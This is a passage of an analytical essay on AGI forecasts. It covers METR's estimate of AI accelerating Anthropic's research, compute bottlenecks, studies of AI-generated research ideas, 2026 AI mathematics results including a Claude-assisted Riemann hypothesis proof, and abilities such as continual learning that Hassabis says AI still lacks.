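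Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster. The concern is reasonable if the speed-up is real, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to judge how strong the case for it is.

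METR has some independence from Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. METR also criticised Anthropic, its host, saying that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. However, Whitfill and the lead author of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* both work at METR, so the main estimates in this field come from a small group of people.

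Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives two other explanations for the speed-up. The first is that Anthropic was catching up with the best models from other companies, which is easier than moving ahead of them. The fall from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included those models supports this explanation, and METR warned that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually low. The second comes from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding on training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

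New methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's baseline period already included those models, so they cannot fully explain a speed-up after October 2025. But another advance of that kind could look very much like AI improving itself.

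The index mainly measures tasks with clear answers. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that it contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's version, which would make it a better guide to AI research than to the rest of Hassabis's definition. METR also gave reasons why it might have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

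### How much faster researchers would have to be

Cotra explains that researchers must speed up by much more than a factor of two to double the overall rate of progress, because part of that progress comes from larger training runs, where METR found no acceleration. If training compute and better algorithms each contributed half of the old progress, and compute still contributes 0.5, algorithms must contribute 1.5 instead of 0.5 for the total to double. They would have to improve three times as fast.

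Researchers also need experiments, which use compute. Cotra assumes s = 1 with equal weights, so research output is the square root of labour when compute is fixed, and making algorithms improve three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. She gives a range of four to nine times as much labour, then raises her estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She notes that this is consistent with the factor of 12 that staff reported in polls. The agreement is interesting, but METR was right to give the polls little weight, and Cotra chose the value of s for simplicity.

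Repeating the calculation with other values of s shows how much the result depends on s. The table assumes that AI caused the whole speed-up and does not account for easy ideas running out.

| Overall speed-up | Needed speed-up in algorithms | Labour needed, s = 0.5 | Labour needed, s = 1 | Labour needed, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 4 times | 2.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 9 times | 3.2 times | 2.8 times |
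| 2 | 3 | impossible | 9 times | 6 times |
| 3 | 5 | impossible | 25 times | 12 times |

If compute limits research as strictly as s = 0.5 implies, AI cannot have doubled Anthropic's progress. This holds even when counting only the 80% that METR attributes to AI, because algorithms would still have to improve 2.6 times as fast, and the maximum is twice as fast. But a speed-up of 1.4 times is possible at s = 0.5 if researchers are about nine times as productive. METR's range therefore includes both values that would refute a strict compute limit and values that fit it well.

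A true doubling could also be consistent with a low s if labour's weight is more than a half, which would raise the ceiling, or if Anthropic increased its experiment compute faster than before. The public version of the study doesn't contain enough information to tell whether either is true.

### Getting more from each experiment

The formula treats an hour of computing as a fixed quantity, but how much researchers learn from that hour depends on how they use it. They might run smaller experiments, choose them better, or make the algorithms more efficient.

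Small experiments offer the largest possible savings. If a test at a thousandth of the full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests for the cost of one full-size test. Companies already run small tests, so these can speed up research further only if AI becomes better at predicting full-size results from them. That may be difficult, because Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that algorithms for a model's initial training improve about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. Some of the best ideas may therefore look unimpressive until someone tests them on a big model.

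Choosing experiments better saves compute at any scale. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 20 medium-sized experiments a month, and one idea in 20 works. If AI helps it discard bad ideas so that one in five of the ideas it tests works, it gets four successes a month instead of one from the same chips. Better selection could explain how Anthropic made faster progress despite a shortage of compute. However, it takes research taste, which some of OpenAI's researchers found lacking in their agents.

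More efficient algorithms seem the most obvious remedy, since they reduce the compute each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu report that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI agent that searches for better algorithms, cut the time needed to train language models by 1%. But efficiency helps less if researchers have to test ideas on models near the frontier. A company that can train twice as efficiently will usually train a more capable model, and experiments near the new frontier then need as much compute as the old ones did. Efficiency increases the number of experiments only if the company keeps its models at the same level or if small tests are good enough.

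Better models also earn more money, which pays for more chips. This loop is slower because someone has to make the chips and build data centres for them. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that AI companies' revenue roughly triples each year, with some exceptions such as Anthropic. They add that investors, rather than customers, provide most of the money the companies spend.

### The cautious case after November

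METR's study does not contradict premise 5, taken literally. At the end of October 2026, AI was not yet improving itself without human involvement. METR was told that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish's summary, one of the study's conclusions was that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model without human help.

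The premise no longer supports a late date as well as it did at Davos, because progress seems to have accelerated substantially with people still in the loop. Hassabis came close to this point in May, when he spoke of "soft self-improvement". The date depends on how fast the whole process runs, and it can run fast even if people remain part of it.

Suppose that in November 2026 the remaining work would have taken eight years at the old pace, and AGI would have arrived in late 2034. At twice the pace, it arrives in late 2030, and at 1.4 times the pace, in mid-2032. If the doubling applies to only half of the work, because the other half involves skills that are hard to check or machines that someone has to build, AGI arrives in late 2032. The uncertainty in METR's estimate is therefore enough on its own to determine whether a forecast of 2030 looks early or late. Several forecasters nevertheless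 moved their dates forward because of the study.

The evidence is strongest against the version of the cautious argument in which a shortage of experiment compute keeps AI from speeding up AI research much. Even a 1.4-fold speed-up is a large change for a company that was already improving its models quickly, and METR found no sign of a hard limit in the coming year. The evidence is much weaker against the view that AI will speed up the parts of research with clear measures of success and leave the rest to people. Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of taste among the reasons human labour could become the bottleneck. As agents make coding and analysis faster, a larger share of the remaining delay comes from deciding what to try, and each wrong decision still uses up a training run.

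## Coming up with the question or the hypothesis

The first half of premise 4 is also about deciding what to try. In the World Economic Forum transcript, Hassabis calls coming up with the question, the theory or the hypothesis "the highest level of scientific creativity". In Hassabis and Manyika, he names the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as the kind that AI could not yet come up with. Ten months after Davos, an AI system helped to prove it. Whether the proof counts against his premise depends on what kind of scientific work it was.

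### Four levels of scientific work

| Level | What the scientist starts from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Solving a posed problem | A question with an unknown answer | In 1650 Pietro Mengoli asked for the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on. Leonhard Euler found it in 1734: π²/6. |
| 2. Proving a known conjecture | A statement that people believe but cannot prove | Pierre de Fermat wrote down his "last theorem" around 1637. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994. |
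| 3. Proposing a conjecture worth proving | A field and its puzzles | Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. |
| 4. Proposing a theory that reorganises a field | Facts that seem unrelated or that current theory explains badly | Charles Darwin's natural selection (1859) explained fossils, animal breeding and the distribution of species together. |

The levels are not strictly ordered by difficulty. A program can print thousands of unproved statements about whole numbers in a second, which is far easier than proving Fermat's theorem. Level 3 is hard because the conjecture has to be worth proving, which means it would settle or connect many other questions. Mathematicians may not know for decades whether a conjecture does that. Riemann mentioned his hypothesis almost in passing, in a short paper on counting primes, and stopped looking for a proof because he did not need one there.

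Work at one level also contributes to work at the others. Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem by proving part of a conjecture that Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura had developed in the 1950s, so his success at level 2 depended on theirs at level 3.

Research taste is the ability to judge in advance which questions and methods will be worth the effort. It matters at every level, since even someone with a fixed problem has to choose an approach. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes it as an intuition that mathematicians develop while struggling with open problems and that also leads them to new conjectures.

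### Research ideas from a language model

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared research ideas from AI and from experts. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to write one idea each. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, wrote ideas on the same seven topics, such as reducing bias or factual errors. All the ideas were about prompting, the way people instruct a language model, so that researchers could later test them cheaply.

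For each topic, the agent retrieved up to 120 papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas. It removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament, repeatedly picking the better of two proposals. A language model then rewrote all the proposals, human and AI, in one style. Finally, 79 reviewers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them.

The AI ideas scored 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference was statistically significant in three tests but modest compared with the spread of the scores. If the scores roughly follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen review of an AI idea would have a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen review of a human idea a little over 60% of the time. The overall scores, 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas, were not significantly different.

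The comparison was somewhat unfair to the humans, because it set their typical ideas against the ones the agent ranked highest from a large pool. Most of the humans thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the agent wrote on each topic were distinct, and the share of new ones kept falling as it wrote more. When one of the researchers picked the best of the agent's ideas by hand, only 17 of the 49 picks matched the agent's own, and the average overall score rose from 4.85 to 5.34. This suggests that the agent was worse at choosing ideas than at producing them, although part of the rise may be chance.

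### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

A proposal can sound original and still fail, so *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Each researcher was randomly assigned an idea within their preferred topics and could adjust details such as the data set, but not the proposed method. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers, and 58 reviewers scored the results without knowing which ideas came from AI.

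| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended up scoring higher on every measure, but with only 43 projects, those differences were not statistically significant. People carrying out AI ideas spent less time on them, 94 hours compared with 113. That probably explains little of the difference in scores, because reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for code quality and for how closely the projects followed the original ideas.

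The study also found that the human experts' scores for the written proposals were mostly a weak guide to the scores after the work was done. The AI proposals that had excited them most tended to excite them less afterwards. Reviewers in the first study had also barely agreed with one another, scoring 56.1% on a measure where chance gives 50%. The best AI judge agreed with them 53.3% of the time. If ordinary experts are this bad at recognising a good idea on paper, matching them is much easier than matching Einstein.

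The AI ideas came from a model that was more than two years old by late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, a paper from October 2026, still lists as unsolved the problem behind those scores, which is how to use experimental results to come up with better ideas. There are informal signs of improvement. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found in November that Google's newest Gemini models sometimes suggested follow-up experiments she had not thought of.

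In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested newer agents on harder questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' authors graded the results and rejected both.

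These agents were given an open question but apparently struggled to turn it into particular hypotheses and experiments that could answer it, which also takes research taste. This is worse for automated AI research than failing to think of new topics would be. But two papers are a very small sample. The authors also knew their own answers, so they may have undervalued a different approach, and they had probably spent far more than six days on the work.

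### Rediscovering old theories

The Einstein test would test for level 4 by training a model only on old texts. Hassabis told Manyika that the answer to whether current systems could pass was "clearly no".

The test is hard to run properly because there are too few old texts. Researchers in Zurich and Cologne trained Ranke-4B, a family of small language models, on about 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of historical text, with cut-off years starting in 1913. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, nearly 200 times as many. The historical models are meant for studying how people of the time thought and wrote, and nobody should expect a model that small to discover general relativity. If it failed, the reason could be a lack of creativity or simply a lack of text. Adding modern text would make up for the shortage but defeat the purpose of the test.

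The other problem is leakage of later text into the training data. A scanned book from 1905 may contain a preface from 1960, and a library may have recorded the wrong date for a reprint. A few pages that mention curved spacetime, among billions, could be enough to reveal the answer. Developers also usually teach a model to hold a conversation by training it on example dialogues written by modern people or AI systems.

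The prompt can also give away part of the discovery. If the developer asks a model with a 1911 cut-off for a theory of gravity that is consistent with special relativity, the developer has supplied the question, and choosing that question was a large part of Einstein's achievement. To test premise 4, the developer would have to ask something as vague as "What should physicists work on next?" and then recognise a promising reply among thousands.

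The design that Kirgis and colleagues used avoids the first two problems. It uses unpublished papers, so developers can test a full-sized modern model that cannot have read the answer. It does not avoid the third problem, because the agents received the question. Someone could repeat the study but give the agents only the field and the earlier literature, then have experts compare the questions the agents choose with those that researchers chose. That would test taste directly, though on much smaller discoveries than relativity.

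### Who posed the questions in 2026

The most impressive AI results of 2026 were in mathematics. The table gives the origin of the question behind each.

| Result | Announced | Origin of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance problem: how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane | May | Paul Erdős, 1946 |
| A better bound on zeros of the zeta function | August | A bound that mathematicians had been improving for decades |
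| Navier–Stokes problem: whether the equations of fluid flow can break down | September | Equations from the 19th century, made a prize problem in 2000 |
| A wider region without zeros of the zeta function | October | A weaker form of Riemann's hypothesis |
| Riemann hypothesis | November | Riemann, 1859 |

People had posed all of these questions before the AI systems started work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes the unit distance result as the first case of a language model resolving a somewhat famous problem. The result is a real achievement at level 2, but Hassabis had already discounted this kind of achievement in January, when he dismissed Erdős problems as evidence of AGI.

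The Navier–Stokes result was also partly human work. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the paper names OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together.

The August result is the most interesting for premise 4, because the model made progress on a different question from the one it was given. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic asked an internal version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it raised a lower bound in a closely related problem from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic calls this an unintended by-product and says that Claude offered to write up the findings as a paper. Moving from a hopeless question to a nearby one with a reachable answer is a basic part of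 research taste. But specialists already cared about the question Claude moved to, so this is still some way from posing a new one.

*Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) announced OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. The list of titles alone does not show how many of the problems the model chose. The two manuscripts on the zeta function show more clearly how the work related to earlier research. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (Norton, 2026) explains that they claim there are no zeros beyond a fixed boundary, at 7/8 in one and 11/12 in the other. Riemann's hypothesis puts the boundary at 1/2. The work used techniques developed by the mathematicians Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, and Dunn said in October that he believed the weaker claim was correct. Both the question and some of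 the tools therefore came from people.

In biology, it can be harder to say who posed the question. Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (September 2026). A group in Copenhagen objected that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If the group is right, humans chose what to study and made some of the findings. Without a full record of what the researchers told the model, outsiders cannot separate its contribution from theirs.

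Attempts at level 4 have been less successful. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Physicists have also failed at this for decades, so one failure is not much evidence that AI is worse at it than people.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis says that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. This would tell mathematicians how closely the number of primes follows a known formula. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

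A Lean proof can mislead if the checker has a bug or if the code proves a slightly different statement from the intended one. On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its library of mathematics, said they had "full confidence" in the proof. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) quotes their joint statement and also describes a physics student's claim to have found a fatal flaw, which experts did not accept.

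The Russian article *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors, that independently written checkers accepted the proof, and that two other tools confirmed that the main theorems matched the intended statements. A further check with Lean's standard kernel, the small program that applies the rules of logic, was still running on 22 November. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). It would now be very surprising if the proof were wrong.

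Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the institute's president said the rules came from "a pre-AI era", and that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize.

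The proof took about six weeks. In Alpöge's account, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he began with a simpler setting where two quite different ideas worked together, then guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for other mathematical objects, using a method that relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude looked at imitating multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude proposed the length of the chain, which needs on the order of a thousand links to deal with primes up to a million. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

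This account comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude and gave it in the week of the company's stock market launch. Outside mathematicians also saw a large human contribution. According to a press report in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Steven Strogatz of Cornell University said Alpöge had clearly played a central role in choosing the ideas to explore, and compared him to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. But the starting point may not have been purely human, since Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

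The proof belongs at level 2 of the four, and Hassabis's distinction still holds, but the proof makes the boundary between the levels less convincing. According to Understanding AI, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in March 2026 that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new link between separate areas. If he was right, someone had to invent that mathematics or find that link, and by Alpöge's account Claude did a good deal of that work. Working out a long proof also involves many small conjectures, so Claude had to keep proposing statements that might be true and might help.

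Unlike Riemann's conjecture, each of those small conjectures serves a fixed goal, so its value can be judged quickly by whether it helps complete the proof. Nobody can tell as quickly whether a new conjecture without such a goal is important. Claude's success is therefore good evidence that AI can invent ideas for a given goal, but much weaker evidence that it can choose the goal.

Mathematicians disagree about how much the proof explains. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Radziwiłł, a professor at New York University, who said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". Alpöge admits that he does not understand all of it himself. This may change fairly soon, because Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

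The result also shows how badly people judge which problems are beyond AI. Five weeks before the announcement, Tao thought a proof might come around 2050, and a week before it, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected one in 2035. Hassabis may be right that posing questions is much harder for AI than answering them, but nobody has a good record of predicting what AI will find hard.

### Can AI learn what is worth trying?

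Coming up with hypotheses may be less mysterious than premise 4 suggests, because it could consist of searching through many possibilities with a learned sense of which ones look promising. AlphaGo played Go this way. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, too many to search, so the system learned to consider only plausible moves. Hassabis himself told Manyika that "intuition is not magic". He described it as implicit knowledge that the brain gains from experience, and thought AI could eventually model it.

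If so, the main obstacle is data. A game of Go always produces a clear result for a model to learn from, but research ideas rarely do. Si and colleagues needed about 4,400 hours of expert work to obtain results for 43 ideas. Developers can use peer reviews instead, and when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given one accepted and one rejected paper, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. But it did little better than chance on the new ideas in the study, so what it had learned about finished papers did not carry over well to proposals.

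In AI research, agents could make data on which ideas work much cheaper to collect. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested completed the engineering alone, for thousands of dollars per question. At that price, a company could have agents carry out a thousand ideas for a few million dollars, record which ones worked, and train a model to predict the outcome. This is the feedback loop that Si and colleagues proposed. The main cost would then be the compute for the experiments.

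A model trained this way would learn which ideas improve a measurable result, but it might not learn which questions matter, since the company has already decided what to measure. The method also works less well where results take months or decades, and too few fields have been reorganised in the past to make up a training set. Searching more widely helps only if the ideas are varied, and the agent in the 2024 study kept returning to the same 200 ideas.

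The objection is therefore strongest for automated AI research, where results arrive quickly and companies have an obvious reason to collect them. It is weaker for AGI as Hassabis defines it, which needs this ability in every field. A general sense of which ideas are promising might transfer between fields, as it seems to in some people, but the studies of research ideas did not test this.

### If people keep supplying the questions

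Even if AI never learns to pose good questions, people could keep doing it. In OpenAI's September account of its automated "research intern," people set the priorities. The main question in AI research, how to get a more capable model from a given amount of computing power, also changes little from year to year. A few hundred experienced researchers could supply many narrower questions.

How much this limits the speed depends on how often the work needs human judgement. Suppose a project takes 12 weeks, or 60 working days. If a researcher spends one day choosing the question and AI does the other 59 days' work in one day, the project takes two days and is 30 times as fast. If it instead needs a day of human judgement every week, those 12 days remain however fast the AI is, so the project can be at most five times as fast. The failures in July suggest that work on open-ended questions was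 closer to the second case. Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof is closer to the first, with human guidance mostly at the beginning, but a computer could check the result of that work.

A speedup limited to five times is still large, so premise 4 may not push back the forecast date for automated AI research by much, unless the forecaster requires that no human be involved at all.

Mathematics could face a different limit. Defector argues that good conjectures are scarce, and that mathematicians come up with new ones while struggling with old ones. If AI settles hundreds of open conjectures with proofs that nobody understands, people may stop developing the intuition that produces new ones. Shorter and clearer proofs would reduce this danger, and a surprising proof can itself raise new questions.

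Hassabis's definition requires the system to come up with the questions itself, so people's ability to supply them makes no direct difference to a forecast of full human capability. A system that depends on people for its questions can still bring AGI closer by speeding up AI research under human direction, which may help researchers find a way to train the missing kind of creativity sooner. A forecaster could therefore accept that AI showed almost no ability at levels 3 and 4 in 2026 and still expect that ability by 2030, but the forecast would depend on faster research finding a method that nobody had yet demonstrated.

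## Missing abilities and the breakthroughs they may need

Besides the ability to pose good questions, Hassabis thinks AI systems lack several abilities that ordinary adults have. He discussed them in April 2026 with Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, before an audience of company founders. Y Combinator's video of the conversation, *Demis Hassabis*, is the original source for his list, which Tom's Guide repeated in October, and for his estimate of the odds that a big new idea is needed.

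He named continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and consistency, and said he thought AGI would require all of them. At Davos he had also mentioned models of the physical world, but in April he left them off the list and described understanding of the physical world as a strength of Google's Gemini models.

| Ability | What it means | How current systems manage without it | What a solution would have to do |
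|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Getting better at a job by doing it | Software adds notes and past conversations to the model's input | Turn experience into lasting skill without damaging older skills |
| Memory | Keeping what matters and finding it when needed | Very long inputs, summaries, searches through saved files | Choose what to keep, correct mistakes and recall the relevant part cheaply |
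| Long-term planning | Pursuing a goal for months or years | Software splits the job into short tasks and people check progress | Notice that a plan is failing and change it without help |
| Consistency | Doing equally well on similar tasks | Repeated attempts, automatic checks, human review | Remove failures that depend on small changes in wording |
| Model of the physical world | Predicting what objects will do | Training on video, simulators, robots in narrow settings | Predict well enough to act in unfamiliar places |

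### Fixed weights and long contexts

A language model holds its knowledge in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights normally stay fixed after release. What a user tells the model goes into its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and is lost afterwards unless software saves it.

A model with fixed weights starts each day with the skill it had on its first day, plus whatever notes someone has put in its context. A new employee may start with general knowledge and a few instructions, but six months of corrections change how she works, and she doesn't need to reread them every morning.

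Hassabis compares the context window to human working memory, which holds about seven digits. A million-token window is far larger, but he says live video fills it in about 20 minutes. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes 24 million tokens, and a month of 20 working days takes 480 million. Text takes far fewer tokens, so an assistant that only reads and writes email could keep a much longer log.

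Keeping information in context also takes far more memory than storing it in a model's weights. Patel (2026), in *What I've been thinking about this weekend*, gives figures for Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. Each token in its context takes up 320 kilobytes of memory, while its weights take up only 0.075 bits per token of training data, about 35 million times less. However, models learn quickly from what is in their context and can use it flexibly.

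A solution would therefore have to move the useful part of each day's experience from the context into the weights. The brain seems to do something similar during sleep, when it replays important episodes. Hassabis studied this process for his PhD, and DeepMind's 2013 Atari program learned partly by replaying its past games. Tan compared current substitutes, such as overnight "dream cycles" for agents, to duct tape, and Hassabis agreed.

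Simply training a model on each day's work tends to damage what it already knows. In October 2025, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues at Meta taught a model new facts and then tested it on general-knowledge questions. Ordinary training cut its score by 89%. Changing only the small part of the model most relevant to the new facts cut the score by 11%, and the model learned just as much. However, remembering facts is much easier to test than getting better at a job.

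Real work also rarely comes with a score to train on. If one model learned from millions of users, it would have to avoid passing one client's secrets to another, and the developer would have to repeat its safety tests as the weights changed. Mowshowitz adds in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that companies replace their models every couple of months, so someone would have to carry over what the old model had learned.

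### Patel, Amodei and Karpathy

Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, called continual learning a huge bottleneck and rejected the view that existing systems would transform the economy even if all progress stopped. In his own summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he said large companies had not rebuilt their work around language models because the models lacked basic abilities, which made it hard to get humanlike labour out of them, and not because management was stodgy. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that he did not expect a solution within the next few years, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him about the problem.

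In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also pointed out that AI companies were training models in advance to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this would be largely wasted effort if a system that learns like a person were close, because such a system could learn Excel on the job. He concluded that expecting AGI soon is inconsistent with being optimistic about this kind of training. But a company can sell a model trained on Excel this year while its researchers look for a better way for models to learn, and it may need the income.

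Amodei thinks the gap probably doesn't matter. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he told Patel in February 2026 that learning within the context falls between a person's short-term and long-term learning. The disagreement is partly about how to define the target. A context can plausibly hold the few weeks of written work that Amodei's "powerful AI" has to handle, but Hassabis's definition requires learning itself.

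Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He still says that current models lack basic learning abilities. "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor," he said of GPT-6 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*.

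Patel now argues that models can do the research that produces continual learning without having that ability themselves. He expects systems that are unusually good at AI research to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and to produce a general learner as a result. Cindy Wu, a reader, replied on X that defining the right measure of progress is most of the work of making AGI. Patel answered with several measures, including how well a model predicts unseen text and how quickly it masters a new video game. These are sensible measures of learning over minutes or hours, but none covers improvement at a job over months. Wu's objection therefore still applies to that ability, which Patel considers the most important.

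Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving research, said in October 2025 that AGI was a decade away, or around 2035. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he expected a "decade of agents" where others had announced a year of agents. He compared agents to employees or interns, and said they mostly could not do the job yet because they lacked intelligence and context. He considered these problems tractable but difficult, and based his forecast on how much work was left. He made it before the mathematical results and research agents of 2026, and his view may have changed since.

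### Memory, planning, consistency and the physical world

Hassabis thinks that even a perfect record would not solve the problem of memory, because the system would still have to find the fact relevant to the decision at hand, and that search takes computation. Current context windows also hold whatever goes into them, including anything unimportant or wrong.

Google DeepMind is returning to AlphaGo's search methods to improve planning. These methods work well in Go because the rules determine exactly which position follows each move. Nobody has such rules for a two-year building project, so a system that planned one by searching ahead would also need a good model of how people and materials behave. Closing the gaps in planning and in modeling the world might therefore depend on the same advance. Researchers have worked on planning at several levels of detail since at least the early 1990s,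 though with far less money than companies spend on AI now.

Long jobs also require consistency. If a job has 100 steps and any error ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the job 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the job 90% of the time. Checks along the way improve these rates only if they catch the errors.

Newer models are not always more reliable. In December 2026 Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was intelligent but in many ways less useful than earlier models. This is one user's impression. In *AI #196*, he called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing.

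Opinions differ on AI's progress in dealing with the physical world. Hassabis points to Genie, a model built on Gemini that generates interactive worlds. Hanson (2026), in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, sees only limited gains so far from physics simulations. Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects AI-controlled robots to do simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed by 2027 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). That would be useful progress, but it would fall far short of the athletic skill in Hassabis's Davos definition.

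### The even odds

Hassabis is fairly sure that AGI needs the abilities on his April list, but he is not sure how researchers will get there. He told Tan that existing techniques might scale up with some incremental innovation, or that "one or two big ideas" might still be missing. He put the chance that big ideas are missing at about 50-50, and did not think there would be more than two. This estimate is separate from his earlier 50% chance of AGI by 2030, because researchers could find a missing idea before then, and existing techniques could take longer even if they are enough.

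He seems to have become more hopeful about this. In December 2025 he guessed that AGI would need one or two more major breakthroughs, and by April he thought there was a 50% chance that it would need any. But The Decoder, reporting on another interview that spring, wrote that AGI still requires "several major advances", including continual learning and better memory. The two accounts are compatible if those advances are missing abilities, some of which may not need a major breakthrough.

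Some evidence suggests that large gains can come without big ideas. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. But these gains were in predicting text, which models could already do, and they may not be a good guide to abilities that models lack.

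Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects engineering to speed up greatly without producing the missing abilities. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he thinks models will be superhuman at programming large clusters of chips within a few years. He writes that this will make experiments much easier but will not make models "dramatically different in nature". Similarly, according to Transformer, AI will probably need new paradigms to learn as much from each example as people do.

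Hanson's view is a problem for both of Hassabis's possibilities. Hanson suspects that clever people mostly have better brain hardware rather than a few general tricks for learning. If intelligence consists of many separate skills, developers may have to work on each of them, and one or two big ideas would not be enough.

### How often big advances arrive

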